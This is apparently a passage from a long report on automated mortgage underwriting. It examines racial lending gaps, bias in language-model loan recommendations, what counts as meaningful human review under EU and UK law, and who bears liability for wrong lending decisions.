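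The legal dispute is over whether the statute's phrase "on the basis of" covers effects. The CFPB argues that it does not, and that liability for effects could push lenders into balancing their decisions by race, which raises constitutional problems. Opponents reply that the Supreme Court treated the same language as covering effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an employment case. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations challenged the rule in a lawsuit filed in Washington, D.C. Two of the four are companies that help lenders detect bias, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

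Two other groups sued in Massachusetts on October 29, according to a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The amended rule was still in force in early November (Legal 500, 2026, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments*).

The CFPB changed only Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act and state lending laws apply separately, and a lender should check what each currently requires before it stops testing for disparate impact.

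### Racial gaps in software and staff decisions

Bhutta and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated how much of the racial gap in mortgage refusals came from lenders treating similar applicants differently. They used confidential records of nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019, all for 30-year fixed-rate loans that lenders had run through Desktop Underwriter (DU), Loan Product Advisor or TOTAL. The records included the applicant's race, credit score, DTI and loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the software's recommendation and the lender's decision.

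Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The software, which does not use race, gave less than a full approval to 14% of Black applicants and 5% of white applicants. If lenders had followed every recommendation, they would have refused fewer people in both groups, but the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points.

The table shows how many percentage points more often lenders refused each group than white applicants.

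| Comparison | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| After adjusting for the AUS recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| After also adjusting for credit score, DTI, LTV, income, loan amount, lender, place and date | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The recorded facts therefore explain more than three quarters of the gap between Black and white applicants. In the early 1990s, a study of Boston lenders by Alicia Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 8 percentage points.

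Staff discretion could have contributed to the remaining 2 points, since lenders often departed from the recommendation. They refused about 7% of the applicants whom the software approved (high-side overrides) and accepted about 40% of the others (low-side overrides). Black applicants were more likely than similar white applicants to lose a loan through a high-side override and less likely to gain one through a low-side override.

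Bhutta and colleagues attribute at least part of the 2 points to differences in risk factors that the records omit, such as savings. The software approved Black applicants 1.5 points less often than white applicants with the same recorded figures. Because it does not use race, the applicants must have differed in something else it assessed.

Their other main evidence is that, among the 100 largest lenders, those that were stricter with white applicants also had larger unexplained gaps for minority applicants. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 points at the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 at the least strict third. Stricter lenders also had fewer early delinquencies on FHA and Veterans Affairs loans, which suggests that their extra requirements screened out real risk.

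This is good evidence that 2 points overstates disparate treatment of Black applicants, but it does not show that there was none. A strict lender refuses more people for reasons outside the records, which also gives its staff more room to treat applicants unevenly. The argument is weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the software's decisions revealed almost no unrecorded difference in risk for them. Bhutta and colleagues still estimated the unexplained gaps at 1 to 2 points when they published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

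At online lenders, where applicants have less contact with staff, the unexplained gap for Black applicants was about 4 points, twice the gap at other lenders. Prejudice in face-to-face meetings is therefore unlikely to explain all of it.

Lenders often attributed the unexplained refusals to incomplete applications or to information they could not verify, which points to the stages after the software has made its recommendation. In a separate survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. An underwriter may have a valid reason to refuse an incomplete file even if it is incomplete because a loan officer unfairly gave the applicant less help.

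### The loan officer and the calendar

In the World Bank's *Disparities in consumer credit*, Jiang, Lee and Liu summarised their study of whether a loan officer's race affects lending decisions. They inferred each officer's race from the names in a national register, then linked officers to the applications they had handled. Lenders were 1.6% less likely to reject minority applicants with a minority loan officer than those with a white one. With an officer of the same race, the reduction was 4.2% for Asian applicants and 1.8% for Hispanic applicants.

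*The Impact of Minority Representation at Mortgage Lenders* (Frame, Huang and colleagues, 2022) found that minority borrowers were more likely to complete an application with a minority loan officer. Loan officers do not normally make the final decision, so this effect probably comes from the help they give and the information they collect. But names are an imperfect guide to race, and some applicants choose their loan officer, so the comparison may reflect other differences between the applicants.

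Automated underwriting seems to reduce the loan officer's influence. Jiang, Lee and Liu found that it increased lending by white officers to minority borrowers and reduced the advantage of having a minority officer. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links these systems to smaller racial gaps in access to credit but slightly larger gaps in its cost. The paper finds access gaps even among applicants with the same bank and loan officer, and concludes that individual factors do not seem to matter much. A lender that finds a gap should therefore examine its procedures as well as particular employees.

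*Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* (Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu, 2026) studies the same problem by comparing lending decisions at different times of the month. Applications arrive evenly through the month, but lenders complete about half of their loans in the final week. At the start of the month, approval rates for Black and white applicants differed by an unexplained 2.4 percentage points. The gap fell to zero by the end of the month. The pattern was stronger among underperforming loan officers and high-turnover lenders.

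An earlier version, *Using High-Frequency Evaluations to Estimate Discrimination*, argued that monthly quotas leave loan officers less room for subjective judgment at the end of the month, and attributed at least half of the approval gap for Black applicants to discrimination. *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes* has replaced that version, and its abstract describes the 2.4 points only as unexplained.

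Unrecorded risk cannot easily explain a gap in approval rates that closes at the end of every month, so the timing is better evidence about discretion than the gap alone. But lenders also choose when to finish a file. If they put off refusals until the next month, approval rates would rise for everyone in the final week, and the gap could narrow even if staff judged applicants the same way all month.

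### Racial bias in language models

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models respond to an applicant's race. The researchers made six copies of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, varying only the applicant's race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

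GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was about as large as the effect of lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. Both gaps were wider for applicants with weaker credit. At a score of 654, the difference in rates was about 0.47 percentage points, which would add roughly $35,700 in interest over 30 years on a $334,000 loan.

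Bowen and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five were less likely to recommend approving them.

A lender is unlikely to tell a language model an applicant's race, but a name or address may suggest it. An assistant that reads the nurse's pay stubs will probably find both. When the researchers replaced race with names that most people associate with Black or white Americans, GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate was 1.3 percentage points lower for the Black names, and the interest rates it suggested were 0.10 percentage points higher. A similar test compared the cities with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents in each state. Suggested interest rates were 0.06 percentage points higher for the cities with the largest shares, but approvals did not differ significantly. The result for names is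 more informative because cities differ in many ways besides race.

The researchers also tried instructing GPT-4 Turbo to avoid bias:

| Instruction | Approval gap | Interest rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
| Use no bias | About zero | 0.14 points |
| Comply with fair-lending laws | About 2.5 points | About 0.25 points |

The plain instruction worked better than the legal one, but neither removed the difference in interest rates. The researchers tested these instructions on applications that stated the applicant's race, so the results do not show whether an instruction would also remove the smaller gaps associated with names.

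A further test shows that a tool can predict repayment and still treat applicants unfairly. In slides from January 2026, Bowen and colleagues report results for 1,000 loans matched to Freddie Mac's repayment records. When they left out race, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested rates helped predict which borrowers would fall behind, and the rates for Black and white borrowers with similar credit did not differ significantly. When they included race, the model suggested rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for similar white borrowers. Delinquency rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

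All eight models date from April 2024 or earlier, and comparable tests of models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Newer models may have smaller gaps, or different ones. A lender can test its own tool by submitting copies of old files with only the applicant's name changed, and should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

### When overrides favour one group

Suppose an AUS refers 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B to a lender's underwriters, and the two groups have similar credit scores, debts and down payments. The underwriters approve 80 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, so the low-side override rates are 8% and 3%. All 2,000 applicants received the same recommendation, so the difference came from the underwriters' decisions.

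If staff treated the groups alike, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in a million. With only 100 applicants in each group, the same percentages would mean eight approvals in one group and three in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The larger difference gives a reviewer good reason to investigate, but it does not establish bias. The reviewer should next look at the documented reasons for the overrides. Suppose the underwriters approved only people who had documented the cause of their missed payments. The same totals could come from two quite different patterns:

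| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all referred applicants | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Pattern 1: approved, out of those with documents | 80 of 200 (40%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| Pattern 2: approved, out of those with documents | 80 of 200 (40%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |

In pattern 1, the underwriters approved the same share of documented cases in both groups. The reviewer should ask why so few applicants in group B supplied documents. Perhaps loan officers phoned applicants in group A to ask for hospital records but left applicants in group B to work out what was missing. That would be disparate treatment if the officers did it because of a protected characteristic, even if the underwriters judged every file fairly.

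In pattern 2, the underwriters accepted documented explanations from group B much less often. This is stronger evidence of bias, but the explanations may have differed in quality. The reviewer should compare the files side by side, preferably without names, to see whether the underwriters applied the same standard.

The reviewer cannot tell from either pattern whether a particular applicant in group B should have received a loan. Some of the 80 approvals in group A may also have been unsound, since the underwriters could have been too lenient with that group. Equal override rates would not show that the underwriters treated the groups equally. If both groups had a rate of 8% but twice as many people in group B had good documents, group B would still have faced a tougher standard.

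When an underwriter learns about the difference, the lender should ask every referred applicant for the same evidence and reconsider earlier refusals under one standard. If the groups differ by race, approving the next few applicants from group B to make up for the difference is itself disparate treatment. It would also do nothing for the people the lender has already refused, and it could leave a new borrower with a mortgage he cannot afford.

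Some lenders have run special purpose credit programmes, which extend credit to groups that meet set criteria. Since July 2026, Regulation B has barred for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as criteria for these programmes, according to Mondaq. The lender sets the terms of a lawful programme in advance, and an underwriter cannot create one for a single file.

Group averages are equally poor grounds for refusing someone. An underwriter who became more cautious with Black applicants because of Bhutta and colleagues' finding about unrecorded risk would be breaking the law. She also has no need to guess at an applicant's savings from his race when his bank statements are in the file.

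## When human review counts as a real decision

If a bank's underwriter signs whatever the software recommends because she cannot do otherwise, the software has made the decision. European and British data protection law gives applicants extra rights when a machine alone has refused them, so it has to distinguish this kind of sign-off from real human review. Those laws would not normally cover the nurse's American loan, but they define meaningful review in more detail than most laws do.

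### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the software recommends refusing the nurse because her credit report lists a $900 monthly loan payment owed by another woman with the same name. The payment raises the nurse's debt-to-income ratio from 40% to 50.6%. Her file contains a letter from the other woman's lender confirming the mix-up. An underwriter who reads the letter should remove the debt and run the file again.

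The underwriter makes her own decision only if she has the authority to depart from the recommendation, the relevant information, the competence to use it and enough time. She also needs to know that the bank will not penalise her for a justified disagreement. Each of the following cases lacks only one of these conditions.

**Authority.** Ruth finds the letter and understands what it proves, but the bank's system only lets her add a comment, and the refusal goes out with it attached. The bank could solve this by letting her send the file to a manager, provided the manager reads the letter and can stop the refusal.

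Omar can reverse any refusal, but he lacks the information to judge one. He sees only the recommendation and the reason "debts too high for income". The letter is in a system he cannot open, so he can only agree or guess. Knowing more about how the model weighs debts would not help him, because its only mistake was counting a debt that was not the applicant's.

**Competence.** A new underwriter reads the letter but believes the software leaves out debts belonging to other people. He concludes that the recommendation to refuse her must be based on something else, and he agrees with it. He may know a great deal about credit, but he doesn't know how this system handles debts wrongly attributed to an applicant.

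Ruth has the authority to reverse the refusal but not enough time to review the file. She gets four minutes for each one, and the letter is on page 61 of 80. With 20 minutes, she would have found it.

**No penalty for justified disagreement.** Omar finds the letter with time to spare, but he signs the refusal because his bank cuts his bonus for every override, right or wrong. A bank can reasonably hold staff to account for overrides without documented grounds, but Omar has good grounds to override here. Managers can also create pressure less directly. If they investigate every default on a loan approved against the recommendation but never review refusals, underwriters will learn that refusing is safer for them.

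In all five cases, the bank's records show that an employee reviewed the file and the bank refused the loan, so a signature is weak evidence of a real decision. A low override rate is also weak evidence, because a good underwriter will usually agree with good software. Notes showing that the underwriter checked whose debt it was would be better evidence.

A decision that meets all five conditions is the underwriter's own, but it can still be wrong. She may have the letter, the time and the authority, and accept the software's figure anyway because of automation bias.

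### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the article applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone, such as whether she will repay a loan. The GDPR's examples of decisions covered by Article 22 include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

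Although the article is worded as a right, the Court treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

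The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

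The Court rejected this division. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have to explain a refusal, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the bank would not have seen how the score was calculated.

The result depends on how lenders use the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The same score would probably not count as a decision at a bank that regularly lent to people with low scores after looking at their circumstances.

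The Court did not define "draws strongly" or set a percentage. Suppose two banks each refuse 980 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores. At the first bank, staff refuse them without reading the files, so the score clearly determines the outcome. At the second, staff read every file and find sufficient reasons of their own to refuse 980 applicants, so the score matters much less. The judgment does not settle how a court should treat the second bank. A European lender that wanted to show it was like the second bank would need records of what its reviewers considered.

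The ruling mainly affects the company that produces the score, because that company must now qualify for one of the exceptions. A lender that runs its own model cannot shift responsibility to an outside company, so the question is whether the lender's own decision was solely automated.

Breaking Article 22 can lead to a large fine. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and the authority concluded that no person had been meaningfully involved. Uber has appealed. The case concerns work rather than lending, but refusing someone a mortgage can also seriously affect them.

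### Explaining the logic to the applicant

People can contest an automated decision only if they know roughly why it went against them. The Court addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated system had assessed her as not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

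The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show which of her data the company used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

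This is a counterfactual explanation, like those Cau and Spano tested, but an applicant would use it to work out what to challenge. If the nurse learned that she would have been approved without the $900 payment, she could check the claim against her own records. The study's participants could not do this because they were judging strangers' applications.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

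The ruling gives the right to the applicant, but an employee who handles her challenge needs to understand the decision at least as well as she does. If a lender buys a score without the right to this information, its reviewer may be in Omar's position, with a reason on the screen and no way to test it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, as the trade body Leaseurope notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

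Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the duties until December 2, 2027 for uses that include creditworthiness assessment, according to the law firm COBALT's summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and until August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14 on human oversight and Article 26 on the organisations that use these systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

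Article 14 is mainly about design. As Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, quote it, oversight must aim to "prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Under the text adopted in 2024, the company that develops a system has to supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
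- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations for people to act on;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The duty on automation bias is unusual because it puts a finding from psychology into law. But it only requires that people can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on automated output, so an on-screen warning might satisfy a narrow reading. An underwriter who knows about automation bias can still miss important information in a loan file.

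Article 26 places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as banks. A deployer must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, report serious problems and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. When a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that financial services law already imposes on them.

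A bank that buys a system can therefore meet its duties only if the developer has met its own. Giving Ruth the authority to reverse a refusal in a policy document won't help her if the product has no way to do it. But if the bank disables an override button that the product does have, the bank is at fault.

### The UK test

The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has now replaced it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The government can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

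The same Act sets a much easier test for the intelligence services than for banks. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Ruth's four-minute review would pass that test because she had an opportunity to reject the refusal.

Whether human review counts as a real decision matters less in the UK than it used to, because since February 5, 2026 the law has allowed most automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Restrictions remain on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other significant automated decisions, the bank must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human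 intervention and contest it.

A British lender can therefore automate its refusals openly and give a proper review to every applicant who asks for one. If reviewing every file would leave only four minutes for each, review on request may protect applicants better, but only if they know they can ask and do so. But a lender that claims its reviewers are meaningfully involved does not have to offer these safeguards, so it has a reason to overstate the reviewers' role.

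The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) gives five criteria for the person involved. She should:

1. review the decision at a point where she can affect the outcome;
2. be able to influence it;
3. have the discretion and authority to change it;
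4. have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
5. take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The draft applies these criteria to every decision about a person, so checking a few files at random is not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect, and the lender should record what the reviewer did. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats those decisions as automated.

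People who design the system or enter its data do not count either, so the loan officer who types in the nurse's income has not made the decision human. An underwriter who verifies the income and then adopts the recommendation is a less clear case. She has done more than enter data, but if she never considers departing from the recommendation, her work is too close to data entry to meet the ICO's criteria.

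The table compares the five conditions with the two sets of rules.

| What the reviewer needs | EU AI Act | ICO draft |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ability to override or reverse the output, and authority from the deployer | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
| Information | Ability to interpret the output and understand the system's limits | Take account of the relevant data and factors |
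| Competence | Competence and training | Training and qualifications |
| Time | Not named, though "support" could include it | Not named, but the review must come early enough to change the outcome |
| No penalty for justified disagreement | Not named | Not among the five criteria |

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarised the ICO's view that reviewers must be confident they will not be penalised for overriding a system. The ICO also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the output and cannot show that they genuinely assessed it. This approach is sensible because it treats a high agreement rate as a reason to look for evidence of assessment rather than as proof that there was none. The ICO's view predates the new Act, but its reasoning still fits the Act's test.

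The ICO's draft guidance may change, so lenders should check which version is current. The consultation closed on May 29, 2026, and the ICO had indicated it would publish the final guidance in the summer, according to Mondaq's August article *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. A code of practice that courts must take into account will follow, but Mondaq did not expect it to take effect until 2027. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

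### Ben Green's argument against oversight requirements

All these rules assume that a suitable person in suitable conditions can catch the system's mistakes. Ben Green, who ran the early loan experiment with Chen, disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight and raised two objections.

Green argues that people are "unable to perform the desired oversight functions", a phrase Kandikatla and Radeljić quote. If oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe, and an agency can adopt a tool it should have rejected, on the assumption that a person will correct the errors. Green also argues that oversight can shift blame from the institution to the employee at the end of the process.

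A lender could run into the same problem. Suppose its model wrongly refuses 100 people a year because it misjudges irregular incomes. The underwriters see the same facts as the model and reverse 10 of the refusals. The lender tells its regulator that a person reviews every refusal, which is true, and puts off repairing the model. The other 90 people gain nothing from the review and may be worse off, because they lose the right to contest an automated decision if the regulator accepts the review as meaningful.

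How far Green's argument applies to mortgages depends on what the underwriter is reviewing. The loan experiments support it when the underwriter reweighs the same facts as the model, but they provide little evidence about how well underwriters check documents. Green was also writing about government, where people often cannot go elsewhere. A refused mortgage applicant can try another lender, though this helps less if most lenders use the same few systems.

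A bank could respond by redesigning the role around what people can do, so that the underwriter checks facts and leaves the risk assessment to the software. This answers much of Green's first objection. But if the underwriter may only correct inputs and must accept whatever the software then recommends, a regulator could reasonably find that the software made the decision. The underwriter would still need the authority to reject the recommendation for a specific reason, even if she rarely used it.

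Kandikatla and Radeljić propose matching the form of oversight to the risk. A person takes part in medium- and high-risk decisions, and for low-risk ones monitors the system and steps in when necessary. This would direct attention to the decisions that matter most. They also want overseers to have training, regular reviews and the independence to challenge the output. But they demonstrate the framework with examples from the literature, including bank loan approvals, and a risk rating cannot show whether a reviewer will notice a mistake.

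The other reply, which is part of Green's own solution, is to require evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show that research supports its proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. A private bank has no close equivalent to this public review, though its regulator could examine the evidence.

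A bank could test fairly cheaply whether its underwriters catch factual errors. It could put a known mistake, such as another person's debt, into each of 50 old files and count how many the underwriters find under normal working conditions. If they find 45, the review catches most errors of that kind, although with only 50 files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. If they find 10, the bank should not cite the review as a safeguard against those errors.

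Risk judgments are harder to test because the bank sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so it can't easily count the wrong refusals its underwriters missed. Under a strict requirement for evidence, a bank could therefore rely on its underwriters to check debts and incomes well before it could rely on them to correct a model that misjudges irregular incomes. Until then, the bank would have to test and repair the model or stop using it for applicants with such incomes.

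## Who is responsible for a wrong decision

A wrong mortgage decision usually involves at least three parties: the company that supplied the software, the lender that used it and the employee who signed. To ask simply which of them is responsible is to run together four questions:

1. Who caused the error?
2. Who could have prevented it?
3. Who is legally liable?
4. Who owes the borrower an explanation?

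Responsibility for a wrong lending decision is often divided. A vendor's tool can cause an error that an underwriter could have caught, while the lender pays for it and has to explain it.

### A wrongful refusal and a bad approval

Suppose the nurse's credit report shows no monthly payment for her student loan. The lender's extraction tool, which a vendor supplies, takes the figure from her loan statement instead and misreads $250 as $1,250. Her debt-to-income ratio (DTI) rises from 40% to 51.8%, above the 50% maximum in Desktop Underwriter (DU), and DU does not approve the loan. Ruth, who has four minutes for the file, sees the ratio and denies the nurse's application without opening the statement.

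A bus driver applies to the same lender for a loan of the same size, with the same monthly payments. He earns $5,200 a month plus $400 in overtime, but the tool reads the overtime as $4,000. This makes his DTI appear to be 37% when it is 61%, and DU approves the loan. Omar has half an hour for each file, and the lender's instructions tell him to compare every income figure with the pay stub. He skips that step and signs. The lender sells the loan to Fannie Mae, and the bus driver stops paying after ten months.

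| Question | Refusing the nurse | Approving the bus driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the error? | The vendor, whose tool misread the statement | The vendor, whose tool misread the pay stub |
| Who could have prevented it? | Mainly the lender, by giving Ruth enough time | Omar, by opening the pay stub |
| Who is legally liable? | The lender, if it broke a rule on refusals | The lender, to Fannie Mae and possibly to the borrower |
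| Who owes the borrower an explanation? | The lender | No refusal notice is due, but the lender must account for the loan to Fannie Mae |

The vendor could have prevented both errors with better software, and the lender could have tested the tool before buying it. Ruth could also have asked for more time on a file whose debts looked odd. But Omar, unlike Ruth, had everything he needed to catch the mistake.

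### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) makes the lender responsible for explaining a refusal. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant she can request them within 60 days. The reasons must be the principal ones and must accurately describe the factors the lender considered.

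"The system declined it" does not meet this standard. Regulation B expressly rejects explanations that cite only the lender's internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score, and citing the system is no more specific. The explanation is also false if DU referred the loan, because the lender then decides whether to refuse it.

When a lender uses both a scoring system and human judgment, Regulation B's official commentary requires its reasons for refusing an applicant to come from the stage at which the application failed. If the applicant fails the scoring stage, the lender must name factors that the system scored. If she passes it and an underwriter then refuses her, the lender must name the factors the underwriter reviewed, even if the software had considered the same facts.

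This matters for high-side overrides. Suppose DU approves an applicant and Ruth refuses him because his employer is closing. If the lender's software fills in the notice from DU's list of risk factors, it might give his credit card balances as the reason. He could pay off his cards, reapply and be refused again. Ruth has to supply the reason herself because only she knows it.

In the nurse's case, the lender might write "excessive obligations in relation to income". That reason is specific and was the real one, so the lender may have complied with the rule on notices even though it was wrong about her debts. Regulation B does not require the lender to state the $1,250 figure. The nurse knows her payments are modest, so the notice gives her grounds to ask which debts the lender counted, but she has to think of asking.

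ECOA does not give anyone a right to a loan, so a mistaken refusal does not in itself violate it. If the lender corrected such errors for white applicants but not for Black applicants, that would be disparate treatment.

The nurse's remedy depends on where the wrong debt came from. If a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the credit bureau, and the applicant can obtain a free copy of the report and dispute the error. This would help if the bureau had confused the nurse with another woman. For the misread student loan statement, she has to persuade the lender to look at the document again, because the bureau's record contains no mistake.

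Under Regulation B, a mechanical, electronic or clerical error in a notice also does not break the notice rule if the lender can show that the error was unintentional and happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. The lender must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the error. A lender that had never tested its extraction tool would struggle to use this defence.

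### The CFPB's circulars on algorithms

The CFPB applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it concluded that a lender cannot excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by saying its model is too complex to understand. On this reading, a lender that cannot find out why its model rejects applicants should not use it for that decision.

Circular 2023-03 covered the CFPB's sample form, which lists common reasons for refusal. A lender cannot choose the closest reason if it does not accurately describe why the applicant was refused. If a model marked an applicant down because of her profession, for example, "insufficient income" would probably be inadequate. If a model penalised an applicant for frequent overdrafts, "information from your bank account" could also be inadequate, because it would not tell her what to change.

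The current status of both circulars is unconfirmed, so lenders should check it before citing either as current guidance. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has since narrowed its reading of ECOA in other respects.

The answer affects the CFPB's likely enforcement more than lenders' obligations. Congress put the requirement for specific reasons in ECOA itself, and the details are in Regulation B, which has more legal force than a circular. The CFPB's July 2026 amendments did not change the rules on notices. A lender could argue that a circular went too far on a particular example, but the regulation would still prevent the lender from blaming the system.

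A lender can comply only if it can find out what happened. Chang warns that a lender may be unable to reconstruct its reasons for a refusal when several vendors' products feed into one another. Suppose the lender uses three vendors' tools: one reads the student loan statement, another summarises the file and a third drafts the notice. If the summary mentions only "high debts", the lender may not discover the $1,250 until the nurse complains.

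### The Earnest settlement

State authorities can also hold a lender responsible for its model. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its underwriting for unfair effects. One of its models used the average default rate of borrowers from an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status. Earnest also allegedly gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them.

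Earnest agreed to change its practices and set up a governance system for its models, including fair-lending tests. The case was settled without a court ruling, so it sets no precedent on what the law requires, and student loans differ from mortgages in many ways. It does show who has to answer when a state brings a case, because the attorney general pursued the company that made the loans rather than the employees who applied its rules.

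The Earnest case also involved an error that an individual reviewer could hardly have caught. An underwriter could see one applicant's college, but she would have needed the results for thousands of applicants to notice that the college default rate disadvantaged one group. Only the lender had those results, so it was the party that could have prevented the harm.

### Representations and warranties

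A bad approval exposes the lender to a different kind of claim. When the lender sells a loan to Fannie Mae, it makes representations and warranties about the borrower, the property and how it underwrote the loan. Fannie Mae relies on these promises instead of underwriting every loan again before buying it. If a promise is false and the defect is serious enough, Fannie Mae can require the lender to buy the loan back.

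In the bus driver's case, a repurchase demand could come about as follows:

1. The tool records $4,000 of monthly overtime, and DU approves the loan using that figure.
2. The lender sells the loan and promises that the data it submitted were accurate.
3. The bus driver stops paying, and Fannie Mae asks for the file.
4. Its reviewer compares the application with the pay stub and recalculates the DTI as 61%.
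5. The loan was never eligible, because DU's maximum is 50%, so Fannie Mae demands that the lender repurchase it.

The bus driver supplied a genuine pay stub, and Omar believed the figure. The lender is still responsible because it promised that the information was right, and the information was wrong. Fannie Mae does not have to prove that anyone lied or was careless. The lender can appeal if it thinks the reviewer made a mistake, and Fannie Mae sometimes accepts a payment or another remedy instead of a repurchase.

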